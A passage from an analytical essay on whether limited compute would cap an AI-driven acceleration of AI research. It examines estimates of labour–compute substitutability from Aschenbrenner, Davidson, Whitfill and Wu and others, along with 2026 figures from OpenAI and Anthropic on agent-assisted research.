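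They do not all multiply, however. The colleagues' factor of 3 to 10 already includes running only informative experiments, so it covers u and part of v. Multiplying it by a further gain from intuition may count the same cancelled experiments twice. Smaller experiments lower c, but they can also lower v, because a small test is a weaker guide to a large model. Good researchers could offset some of this by learning how small results relate to large ones, which Aschenbrenner suggests they should work on early. Intuition and small experiments would then be worth more together than separately.

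The gains also have different limits. Because u cannot rise above 1, a lab where bugs ruin half of all runs can gain at most a factor of two by fixing them. Intuition can keep improving as results accumulate, but researchers still have to run the experiments whose results they cannot predict. Only c could in principle keep falling by large factors.

Multiplying the speed ceiling by these savings also risks double counting. Checking code for longer to run it less often substitutes labour for compute, and σ already measures how far that is possible. Someone who takes a ceiling of 5 from the formula and multiplies it by a tenfold saving from careful checking counts the same substitution twice. But an improvement in what researchers can do with any amount of compute, such as a new theory that predicts large results from small ones, could raise the ceiling itself.

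Aschenbrenner's evidence is strongest on past efficiency gains. For image recognition, research on public methods shows gains of about 0.5 OOMs a year over nine years, and Epoch AI found a similar but less certain trend for language models. Researchers made these gains while their compute was growing. His evidence for what they could do with a fixed amount of compute is the estimate from colleagues, the intern's story and Wei's remark. Finally, he finds it hard to believe that 100 million copies of someone like Alec Radford, a particularly productive OpenAI researcher, could not make compute ten times more productive. He also writes that it is reasonable to be uncertain, but unreasonable to be confident that AI systems will fail to get around the bottleneck just because people would. This is a fair answer to someone who claims a hard limit, but it gives little reason to settle on ten instead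 of, say, four.

### Efficiency gains that pay for experiments

Better software could also allow more experiments. Each tenfold gain in training efficiency lets the same chips train ten times as many models of a given quality, so one discovery can help free up compute for finding the next. Aschenbrenner points to the falling cost of running models. In less than two years, the cost of getting about half the questions right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell almost a thousandfold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash performed close to the level of the original GPT-4 and cost customers 57 to 85 times less. He expects automated researchers to find similar gains quickly and use them to run 100 times as many experiments on reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

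This evidence is more solid than the conversations, but it covers less than his argument needs. He cautions in Situational Awareness that savings in inference may not correspond to savings in training. The MATH figure is for only one level of performance on one test, and the prices customers pay also depend on competition and profit margins.

He adds that better methods of spreading training over many sites could make the inference chips usable too, probably giving ten times more compute. That looks too high on recent figures. At the end of 2025 the largest site had the equivalent of 470,000 H100 chips, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, by Epoch AI's estimate. Pooling all three companies' chips would have given less than nine times the compute of that one site. R&D already accounts for about half or more of compute spending at OpenAI and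 Anthropic, so moving the rest to R&D would at most roughly double R&D compute. The automated researchers would also need many of those chips. In any case, adding chips would enlarge the experiment budget, whereas the other tenfold claim is about using a fixed budget better.

Efficiency gains matter most after the first few months. In the earlier example, the first OOM took about ten weeks and each further one needed three times as many experiments, but the compute needed per experiment stayed the same. If every OOM of software progress cuts the compute needed for a useful experiment to a tenth, the second OOM takes three weeks, the third less than one, and the lab has all five after about fifteen weeks. If it cuts the compute only to a third, each OOM takes about ten weeks and the lab needs a year. So, with these invented numbers, the tenfold pace lasts only if each OOM of progress reduces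 the compute per experiment by a factor of at least about three. That depends mainly on whether useful experiments can stay the same size while the largest models become more capable.

Aschenbrenner has another reason to expect progress to last. He estimates that over four years, algorithmic efficiency improved a hundredfold while the quality-adjusted research staff of a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. A hundredfold gain in software would therefore provide more automated effort than the next hundredfold gain requires. But at his trend of 0.5 OOMs a year, the compute of the largest training runs also grew a hundredfold in those four years. His calculation attributes the progress to the researchers alone, so it doesn't show how much they would have made with only their original chips.

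### The path to tenfold

Aschenbrenner expects the speed-up to arrive in stages. On his slower path, which applies if the last parts of the job prove hard to automate, the three stages of automation bring a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times in 2027 or 2028, and at least 10 times in 2028 or 2029. On his faster path, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence a year later.

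If each of the two early stages lasts a year, software improves by 2.25 to 2.5 OOMs before the tenfold stage begins, compared with 1 OOM at the normal pace. So the labs would already have found many of the easier improvements.

They would also have made some of the one-time savings. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to code better than the best engineers before they can do everything else that research involves, so they would probably remove most bugs early on. Because he measures every speed-up against human researchers, those savings still count towards the factor of ten, but they are already part of the factor of three. The increase from 3 to 10 would have to come much more from choosing better experiments and running them with less compute.

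## The middle view: fast at first, limited later

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, agrees with the sceptics that a fixed supply of compute probably limits how fast AI software can improve, but he disagrees about when the limit takes effect. In a research note from April 2025, he concludes that compute is unlikely to block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He describes the note as rough and this conclusion as his best guess.

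He thinks ρ in the formula for research output most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. As he understands it, economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15 (a σ of 0.45 to 0.87), so most of his range lies above theirs. He has no measurement from AI research to support his range, and relies instead on arguments that figures from manufacturing would overstate how tightly compute limits AI research.

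### Why manufacturing may be a poor guide

Economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions while compute stayed the same. Over a twofold change, σ hardly affects the formula's result. With α = 0.5, doubling the labour raises output by 38 per cent if σ is 0.7 and by 41 per cent if σ is 1. Davidson calls extrapolating from such data to an intelligence explosion "truly heroic". He is right to distrust the ceiling of 5 that a σ of 0.7 implies, but this doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher, because a formula applied far outside its data can err in either direction.

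Estimates of σ also tend to be higher when they cover longer periods. Davidson explains this with a hypothesis from the economist Chad Jones. If a factory gets twice as many workers and no new machines, the workers at first get in each other's way, but over time the managers reorganise production to make use of them. In Jones's model σ is therefore 1 in the long run. A factory might take years to reorganise, while fast-thinking automated researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

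The analogy has a weakness besides speed. Over the long run, businesses have mostly had to adapt to more capital per worker, whereas automated researchers would have to adapt to far less compute per researcher. Economic history has no obvious case of labour growing a thousandfold while capital stayed fixed. Finding new ways to do research may also itself take experiments.

Davidson also mentions an extreme case where unlimited automated researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces compute entirely. He doesn't think this is feasible. It also wouldn't save chips, because automated researchers run on chips and use far more computation to multiply two numbers than a chip needs to do it directly.

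His next argument is that economic estimates count workers but not how clever or fast they are. Research depends heavily on ability, and he cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that a lab staffed entirely at the level of its best employee would progress about six times faster. But in the formula, a cleverer or faster workforce is simply more labour, which the ceiling already allows for. Ability raises the ceiling only if it also increases what researchers learn from each unit of compute. If they learn B times as much, the ceiling becomes

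Y = B · α^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.7, doubling what a lab learns from its compute would raise the ceiling from 5 to 10. So Davidson's argument needs the same evidence as Aschenbrenner's claims about better experiments.

Davidson gives more weight to the argument that the ceilings themselves are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of maximally superintelligent researchers would speed up today's progress less than tenfold, which rules out a ρ below −0.3. He also doubts a ceiling below thirtyfold, which rules out most values below −0.2. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and a list of things abundant labour could do, such as running smaller experiments, stopping failing ones early and optimising every part of the system. He expects manufacturing data to overstate the bottleneck because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

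Davidson derived his range for ρ by judging how fast research could go and then working out which values would allow it. Using this range to defend the tenfold claim is circular, because he had already assumed a ceiling well above ten. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and he thinks someone should explore that position.

Finally, he argues that a lab needs only one route to better AI that avoids the compute bottleneck. In the formula, a shortage of compute holds back all research, but real labs can shift their effort to whatever work needs the least compute. Perhaps they could make a lot of progress by building better tools around existing models, or by having models generate their own training data.

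How much progress such a route allows matters as much as whether it exists. Suppose a tenth of today's progress, or 0.05 OOMs a year, comes from work that needs almost no compute, and automated researchers do that work a hundred times faster. This alone would produce five OOMs in a year. But the lab would have to find, in one small part of the field, improvements that would have taken a century at the old pace. If the route ran out after one OOM, the lab would be short of compute again within a few months.

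Davidson adds that better software lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips, although this helps less if only near-frontier experiments count. His arguments about the limits of the data justify much more uncertainty about σ, in both directions. His arguments about smaller experiments and compute-light routes suggest that σ is higher for AI research than for factories, but they don't establish how much higher.

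### Speed and acceleration

The table shows what his range implies for the pace of research with fixed compute, again with α = 0.5.

| Labour, as a multiple of today's | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

Davidson says that the predictions do not differ much until labour has grown by about five OOMs. This understates the difference, which is already threefold at a thousand times today's labour. But even at the low end of his range for σ, about 800 times today's labour would make progress ten times as fast, and the millionfold increase in Aschenbrenner's essay would make it 24 times as fast. If Davidson is right about σ, progress could start out faster than Aschenbrenner claims.

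Research might not keep speeding up after that, because extra labour adds less and less. At ρ = −0.2, the low end of Davidson's range, 1 per cent more labour raises research output by 0.5 per cent today, but by only 0.2 per cent once labour has grown a thousandfold and 0.06 per cent after a millionfold increase. For better software to keep accelerating progress, the returns to research effort would have to exceed 5 after the thousandfold increase and about 17 after the millionfold one. Compute would therefore weaken the feedback from better AI long before it capped the speed of research, which would be at only a third of its maximum after the thousandfold increase.

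He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines it as at least five OOMs of growth in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware, which is the same amount of progress the tenfold claim requires. So one of the best-known critics of the compute objection still considers the claim less likely than not. He also says he isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome.

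### Are labour and compute in balance today?

These calculations set today's labour and compute both to 1 and give them equal weight. A commenter on Forethought's note objects that this assumes the two are in balance now, which would be a remarkable coincidence because compute has grown much faster than labour. The commenter imagines a world with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. Bob could use the same formula to predict that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only about four times faster, yet today's labs are obviously much more than four times faster than Bob.

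The comment also argues that experiment compute has grown by about eight OOMs in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped to start the boom in neural networks, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown by three or four. If σ were 0.7 and the inputs were in balance today, doubling the research staff in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 1 per cent. That is hard to believe, because small teams were changing the field at the time.

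Davidson replied that neither input can be close to worthless at the margin, since labs pay very high salaries for top researchers and researchers keep asking for more compute. The balance also needn't be a coincidence, because a company that spends sensibly buys more of whichever input currently adds more per dollar. But he found the historical argument against the simple formula compelling and took it as a further reason to put ρ above −0.2. He thinks the argument is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, because their number has changed much less than compute has.

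Greenblatt and Lifland make a related argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less algorithmic progress should expect a lab with a huge number of automated researchers to make much more.

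The comparison gives a reason to doubt that today's workforce happens to be exactly large enough. But it can't settle the value of σ, because any σ below 1 allows a large loss from cutting labour and a small gain from adding it. At σ = 0.7, a lab would be about 200 times slower with a 900th of today's labour, but only 4.5 times faster with 900 times as much.

Company budgets offer a more direct test. The comment's author points out that if σ is well below 1, AI companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but thinks this is plainly not happening.

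### A forecast with three main inputs

Davidson first examined the software feedback loop with Daniel Eth in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed a σ of 1 and compared the growth of the research workforce with the pace of software improvement. They found that software probably improves fast enough for automated research to keep accelerating. They considered fixed compute a major obstacle but saw plausible ways around it. In April, Davidson wrote that a σ of 1 was probably a bit too high.

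He and Tom Houlden kept that assumption, however, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). They simulate what happens after AI systems take over all research at a company, with compute fixed and no pauses for safety checks or for people to catch up. They replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, so labour grows 900-fold. This is about a thousandth of the increase that Aschenbrenner expects, although the workforce grows further as software improves.

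With S for the level of software, C for experiment compute and L for labour, the growth rate of software in their model is proportional to

(C^α · L^(1−α))^λ · S^(−β)

Labour L rises in proportion to S, because better software supplies more research labour. The exponent λ, below 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β − λ(1−α)) times as long as the last. With the central values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so progress slowly accelerates.

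Davidson and Houlden sum up this feedback in a number, r = λ(1−α)/β, which has to be above 1 for progress to speed up. They ran the simulation many times with random values for three main inputs and a less important input for duplicated work.

| Input | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
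| Remaining room for software to improve | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs |

As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero, so every simulated explosion eventually ends. Software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year in about 60 per cent of the runs, and at least ten years in about 20 per cent.

These are years of total progress, which includes growth in compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year and that software supplied half of that growth. Three years of total progress from software alone would therefore equal six years of normal software progress. Ten years of total progress would equal twenty years of software progress, twice the ten years in the tenfold claim.

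| Total progress in one year | Equivalent software progress | Growth in effective compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | at least 6 years | at least 3 OOMs | 57% |
| at least 5 years (the tenfold claim) | at least 10 years | at least 5 OOMs | not given; perhaps 40% |
| at least 10 years | at least 20 years | at least 10 OOMs | 18% |

The figure of 40 per cent is an interpolation between the two figures Forethought reports. Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress counts only the software half of progress, so it is not comparable with the 18 per cent. When only software is counted, his claim's chance in the forecast is near the top of Davidson's earlier range of 10 to 40 per cent. The median result is a little over six years of software progress in a year.

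Two variants of the model give similar results for three years of progress. One adds the time needed to retrain models, which barely changes either probability. In the other, AI assistance builds up gradually before full automation. This variant raises the chance of at least ten years of total progress in one year to 32 per cent, partly because it uses more optimistic inputs. The published forecast still had its original figures at the end of October 2026.

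### How much depends on the inputs

Davidson and Houlden warn readers to pay attention only to the first digit of their probabilities, and the way they chose their inputs supports that warning. They based the starting speed-up partly on a survey of five researchers, whose direct guesses implied that software progress would go about ten times faster. When the same people estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied a total of 28 times. Another estimate, of 21 times, starts from researchers' guess that they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. But the automated researchers would have a 900th of the compute for each hour of human-speed thought, a far larger cut than the question covered.

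A calculation from the economic model gives 15. The central value of 8 is lower than all of these estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have found some of the easy improvements before full automation. The discount is reasonable, though its size is a judgement.

The room for improvement is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They allow 2 to 6 OOMs for closing that gap and another 4 to 10 for learning more efficiently than people do. If the total is only 6 OOMs, one year at the tenfold pace would use up nearly all of it, and progress would slow well before the end.

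Davidson and Houlden estimate r in several steps, starting from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They multiply this by almost three, to get 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because labs keep improving models after the main training run. They then lower the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger computers to design for, and to 1.2 because returns will have worsened by 2030. If any one of these adjustments is off by a fifth in the wrong direction, r falls below 1.

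A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives compute a much larger role. It uses growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software at AI labs, and assigns compute two thirds of the weight in research. Total research input then grows at about 1.15, close to the rate for software. But automated researchers add only to labour, which has the remaining third of the weight, so the effective return falls to about 0.3, below the bottom of the range in the simulation. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of software progress. The critique proposes experiments to settle such questions, including one in which researchers get randomly chosen compute budgets.

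Assuming a σ of 1 also makes the forecast more optimistic than Davidson's own view in April. After the discount for duplicated work, the 900-fold increase in labour counts as about 230-fold. This gives the model's starting speed-up of 15 at σ = 1, and 7.5 at σ = 0.83. The central speed-up of 8 already allows for a difference of that size, but the value of r does not. With the other central values unchanged, r would start at about 0.6 if σ were 0.83, and it exceeds 1 only if σ is above about 0.94. In most of Davidson's preferred range, progress would therefore start several times faster than today and then slow down.

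## Evidence from AI companies: can researchers replace compute?

None of these values of σ comes from measurements of AI research. Whitfill and Wu made what they call a first estimate of σ for frontier AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Their main results use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the dates they list add up to only 25.

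### What companies buy when compute gets cheaper

Outsiders can't observe algorithmic progress inside a company, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what the companies bought. They assumed that a company picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the amount of research it wants. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, the company uses more of it, and σ determines how much more:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

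Here K is research compute, H the number of employees, w their average pay and r the price of compute. If the price of compute halves while pay stays the same, compute per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ. If σ is 0.5, the company uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee, so it spends less on compute than before. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, so its compute bill doubles. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ with a regression, fitting a line to the data. They gave each company its own constant, so only changes within a company over time affect the estimate.

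They did this in two ways. The first regression measured compute as an amount of calculation and put σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily stand in for compute. The second replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is proportional to K/T, where T is the compute that went into training its models that year. This adds a term to the equation:

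ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion. In the notation of Davidson and Houlden's model, Whitfill and Wu show that if compute is fixed and σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ(1−α) must be greater than β, which is the stricter condition Davidson and Houlden use. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of people could then set off an explosion without automated researchers. However, these conditions are for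 acceleration that never stops, and the tenfold claim needs only a large jump in speed.

### Why one dataset gives opposite answers

A hypothetical example gives both results. Suppose that pay stays the same, the price of compute halves, and a company triples its spending on research compute per employee, so each employee has six times as much compute. The company's largest training runs also grow sixfold over the same period.

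The estimate of σ depends on whether the input is measured as raw compute or as near-frontier experiments. When the price of compute halved, the company's use of it per employee rose sixfold, so σ for raw compute is ln 6 / ln 2, or 2.6, and the company appears to have readily replaced labour with compute. But a near-frontier experiment now takes six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much, and the company still runs as many per employee as before. Measured in experiments, σ is therefore zero, and the company appears to have had no alternative to running them.

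The real data follow the same pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, near-frontier experiments became more expensive, and the companies spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on pay. A rising share of spending on an input implies that buyers are substituting towards it if its price fell, but that they find it hard to avoid if its price rose. The choice between the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which spending data can't show.

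Neither value of σ is believable for AI research at every mix of labour and compute. If α is 0.5 and σ is 2.58, the formula implies that a lab with no chips would still progress at about a third of today's pace. If σ is zero, a lab with balanced inputs would gain nothing from hiring another researcher, which is hard to reconcile with what labs pay researchers.

### Problems with the data

The assumed 1:3 ratio of research to training compute is the biggest problem. As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, fixing it for every company and year amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. But a company might respond to more expensive experiments by running fewer of them and hiring more people to plan each one, which is the substitution σ should measure. Because the dataset holds the number of experiments constant, it can only capture the change in headcount.

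The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. That regression accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in compute per employee, but much of this close fit results from how Whitfill and Wu constructed the data. They argue that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to it should not change σ. With data constructed this way, adding it was almost bound to change σ, so the change is poor evidence against the raw-compute version.

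The data on the other variables are patchy too. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and don't separate researchers from sales or office staff. For pay, Whitfill and Wu had financial statements from DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and from OpenAI for 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used cloud rental rates and partly guessed which chips each company was using. If a company released no major model in a given year, they reused its training compute from the year before.

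Even with better records, the first regression could not separate the effect of falling chip prices from the effect of AI companies learning that larger models work better. Both happened over the same decade, while training runs grew. Because of what they learned, companies would have bought more compute even at constant prices, so the regression probably overstates σ.

The result is fragile because the estimate depends on which version of the data is used. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true value should usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate.

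| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local pay levels used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

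The last row addresses possible reverse causation. If researchers become more productive, they may both earn more and use more compute, which would look like a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the pay differences explained by general wage levels where each company is based. This hardly changed the raw-compute result. In the near-frontier version, local wages predict the companies' relative prices only weakly, and the margin of error includes 0.77, the value required for the tenfold claim.

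Whitfill and Wu describe all of these variants as qualitatively similar, but one raw-compute estimate falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. They say only that it uses a different method of calculating compute prices. The difference matters much more for endless acceleration than for the tenfold claim. With α at 0.5, a σ of 0.89 limits the speedup to around 300 times, and a millionfold increase in labour would speed up research about 75 times. The raw-compute estimate for 2020 onwards, the years most like the present, is so imprecise that it fits almost any value from the earlier debate.

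Better software is another reason to expect a raw-compute σ closer to 1. If efficiency gains make each test cheaper, the effective price of compute falls faster than the price of chips. Using Epoch AI's growth rates for hardware and software, and assuming researchers' pay is flat, the spending pattern behind the 2.58 estimate would imply a σ of about 1.3. At that value, fixed compute still wouldn't put a ceiling on the pace of research, but researchers would substitute for compute much less easily than at 2.58.

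Whitfill and Wu's estimates, like those from manufacturing, ignore differences in ability and speed. They are therefore weak evidence about σ in general and even weaker evidence about automated researchers.

### An earlier estimate from computer vision

Published research papers provide a different kind of evidence because they allow comparisons between teams working at the same time. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied models for two standard computer vision tasks: saying what a picture shows and finding the objects in it. Their combined sample had 136 models from papers published between 2012 and 2021.

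For each model, they recorded how much it improved on the results that other researchers were using as a baseline, and estimated how much compute it used. To measure how good each team was, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal from its authors' records. The network had to reduce those records to a single number. On papers not used in training, this number explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in citations and journal quality, roughly four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

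Besiroglu and colleagues found that 1 per cent more compute was associated with about 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more research talent, by their measure, with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. They had assumed a σ of 1, and they tested whether this was reasonable by re-estimating σ on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The estimates clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

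At face value, this favours Aschenbrenner. A σ of 1 implies no ceiling, and on these figures a tenfold speed-up would take roughly 2,300 to 4,000 times as much research talent, far less than the millionfold increase he expects.

But the papers measure a different kind of substitution. They count the compute that went into the published model, but not the trials and failures that led to it. They measure progress as the gain in accuracy, which a team can also achieve by training a larger model with no new idea. A σ of 1 here suggests that a stronger team can reach the same accuracy with a smaller model, but the team might still need as many experiments to find the same improvement. Besiroglu and colleagues also used an approximation that is most accurate when σ is close to 1, and their measure of talent has no natural unit, so it is unclear what doubling it would mean. Their result is evidence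 against compute and talent being rigid complements everywhere in AI, but it can't show what happens when a lab has thousands of times more labour and the same chips.

### OpenAI's record for 2026

Whitfill and Wu's data end before AI agents did much research work. Agents have since added labour at AI companies very quickly, which should make σ easier to observe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, now uses more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth use more than $7,000.

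The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August 2026 it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute grew significantly over the same period, so the rise may not show that extra labour helps researchers do more. Researchers may also have run more experiments by making each one smaller, which can't be checked because OpenAI doesn't publish the compute used per experiment. The count also doesn't measure how much researchers learned from the experiments.

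We could learn little about σ even from perfect data from this period. If we generously assume that an hour of agent time is worth an hour of a researcher's time, labour has grown by a factor of 4.1. The table shows the speed-up that the formula predicts when α is 0.5.

| σ | Speed-up with fixed compute | Speed-up if compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
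| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

With fixed compute, the σ from manufacturing and Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate give rates of progress that differ by only half of today's pace. If compute doubles, the difference shrinks to a fifth of today's pace, which no outsider could detect. If compute grows about fourfold, as Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity did in 2025, it matches the growth in labour. Every σ then gives a speed-up of about four, because σ affects the result only when the ratio of labour to compute changes.

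On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its new Astra models to more secure systems for safety reasons, which briefly changed the supply of compute for some of its research. The next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. OpenAI says staff reported finding other uses for the compute. So researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if compute was scarce. But OpenAI did not report whether the replacement experiments were as useful, and it moved compute between models rather than replacing it with labour.

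OpenAI says that compute limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. People remain one of those bottlenecks. They set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in over half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Anthropic's record for 2026

Anthropic has published larger numbers. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic expects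 the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR is sceptical of such surveys because its own research found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds up their work. But it also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or carries out large parts of the task under close direction. Claude does not yet work fully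 autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August. If they ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 90,000 people working eight-hour days.

Yet the company as a whole has sped up much less. In its August risk report, Anthropic judges that AI assistance makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

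A fourfold gain in individual output and a less than twofold gain in research speed fit the formula if σ is a little below 1. With α at 0.5 and σ at 0.7, four times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast. But the staff may have overestimated their gains, and the work still done by humans could explain the gap without a compute shortage. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic already reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

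The growth in Anthropic's compute complicates this further. Its R&D compute spending in the first half of 2026 was roughly five times that of a year earlier, judging by the lowest figures consistent with its accounts. The company's estimate of its speed-up compares its actual research with hypothetical research done on the same chips without AI assistance. Nobody can observe the hypothetical case, so Anthropic's staff would have to guess how much of the extra compute people could have used well without AI.

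Anthropic's position on full automation is close to the compute objection. It expects that if AI systems build their own successors, the pace of progress will depend entirely on the availability of compute, or on how quickly those systems discover efficiency gains. Aschenbrenner could accept this, because he expects those gains to come quickly. Still, Anthropic, which knows its own research in detail, seems to expect compute to replace labour as the main constraint at that stage.

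### Experiments that could measure σ

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose critique, mentioned earlier, gives compute two thirds of the weight in research, think researchers have already learned much of what they can from existing data and see controlled experiments as the best way forward. The proposal most relevant to σ is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve AI software. In a normal lab, the best people and the most promising projects tend to get the most chips, so a team's success may be due to talent, a good idea or compute. With random budgets, the amount of compute a team gets would not depend on its talent or ideas.

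To estimate σ, such a trial would also have to vary labour. If σ is 1, ten times the labour speeds up research by the same factor at any compute budget (about 3.2 if α is 0.5). If σ is 0.7, ten times the labour speeds it up by a factor of 2.4 for teams with a normal compute budget, but only 1.5 for teams with a tenth of that budget. A trial with enough teams might detect a difference of that size. The organisers could measure each team's progress as the reduction in training compute relative to a well-tuned baseline.

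This is more practical with AI agents than with people alone, because copies of an agent have the same ability and a lab can assign ten or ten thousand of them to a task. Trammell's proposed test already varies the number of agents. Adding random compute budgets would vary both inputs, over a range much closer to the one in the tenfold claim than any company's history covers.

Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. A cheaper option is to check whether past advances came mostly from labs with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers wherever they worked. They warn that experiments can still mislead if the underlying model of research is wrong. Testing a method at the frontier also takes a training run that only a few companies can afford.

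Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate σ. As of October 2026, no results from such a trial appear to have been made public.

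## Do small experiments predict what works in large models?

Aschenbrenner's first way around the bottleneck is to run smaller experiments. How far this helps depends on how small a test can be and still show what would happen in the largest models. Whitfill and Wu express this as an extrapolation factor, x, in their count of near-frontier experiments:

E = x · K / T

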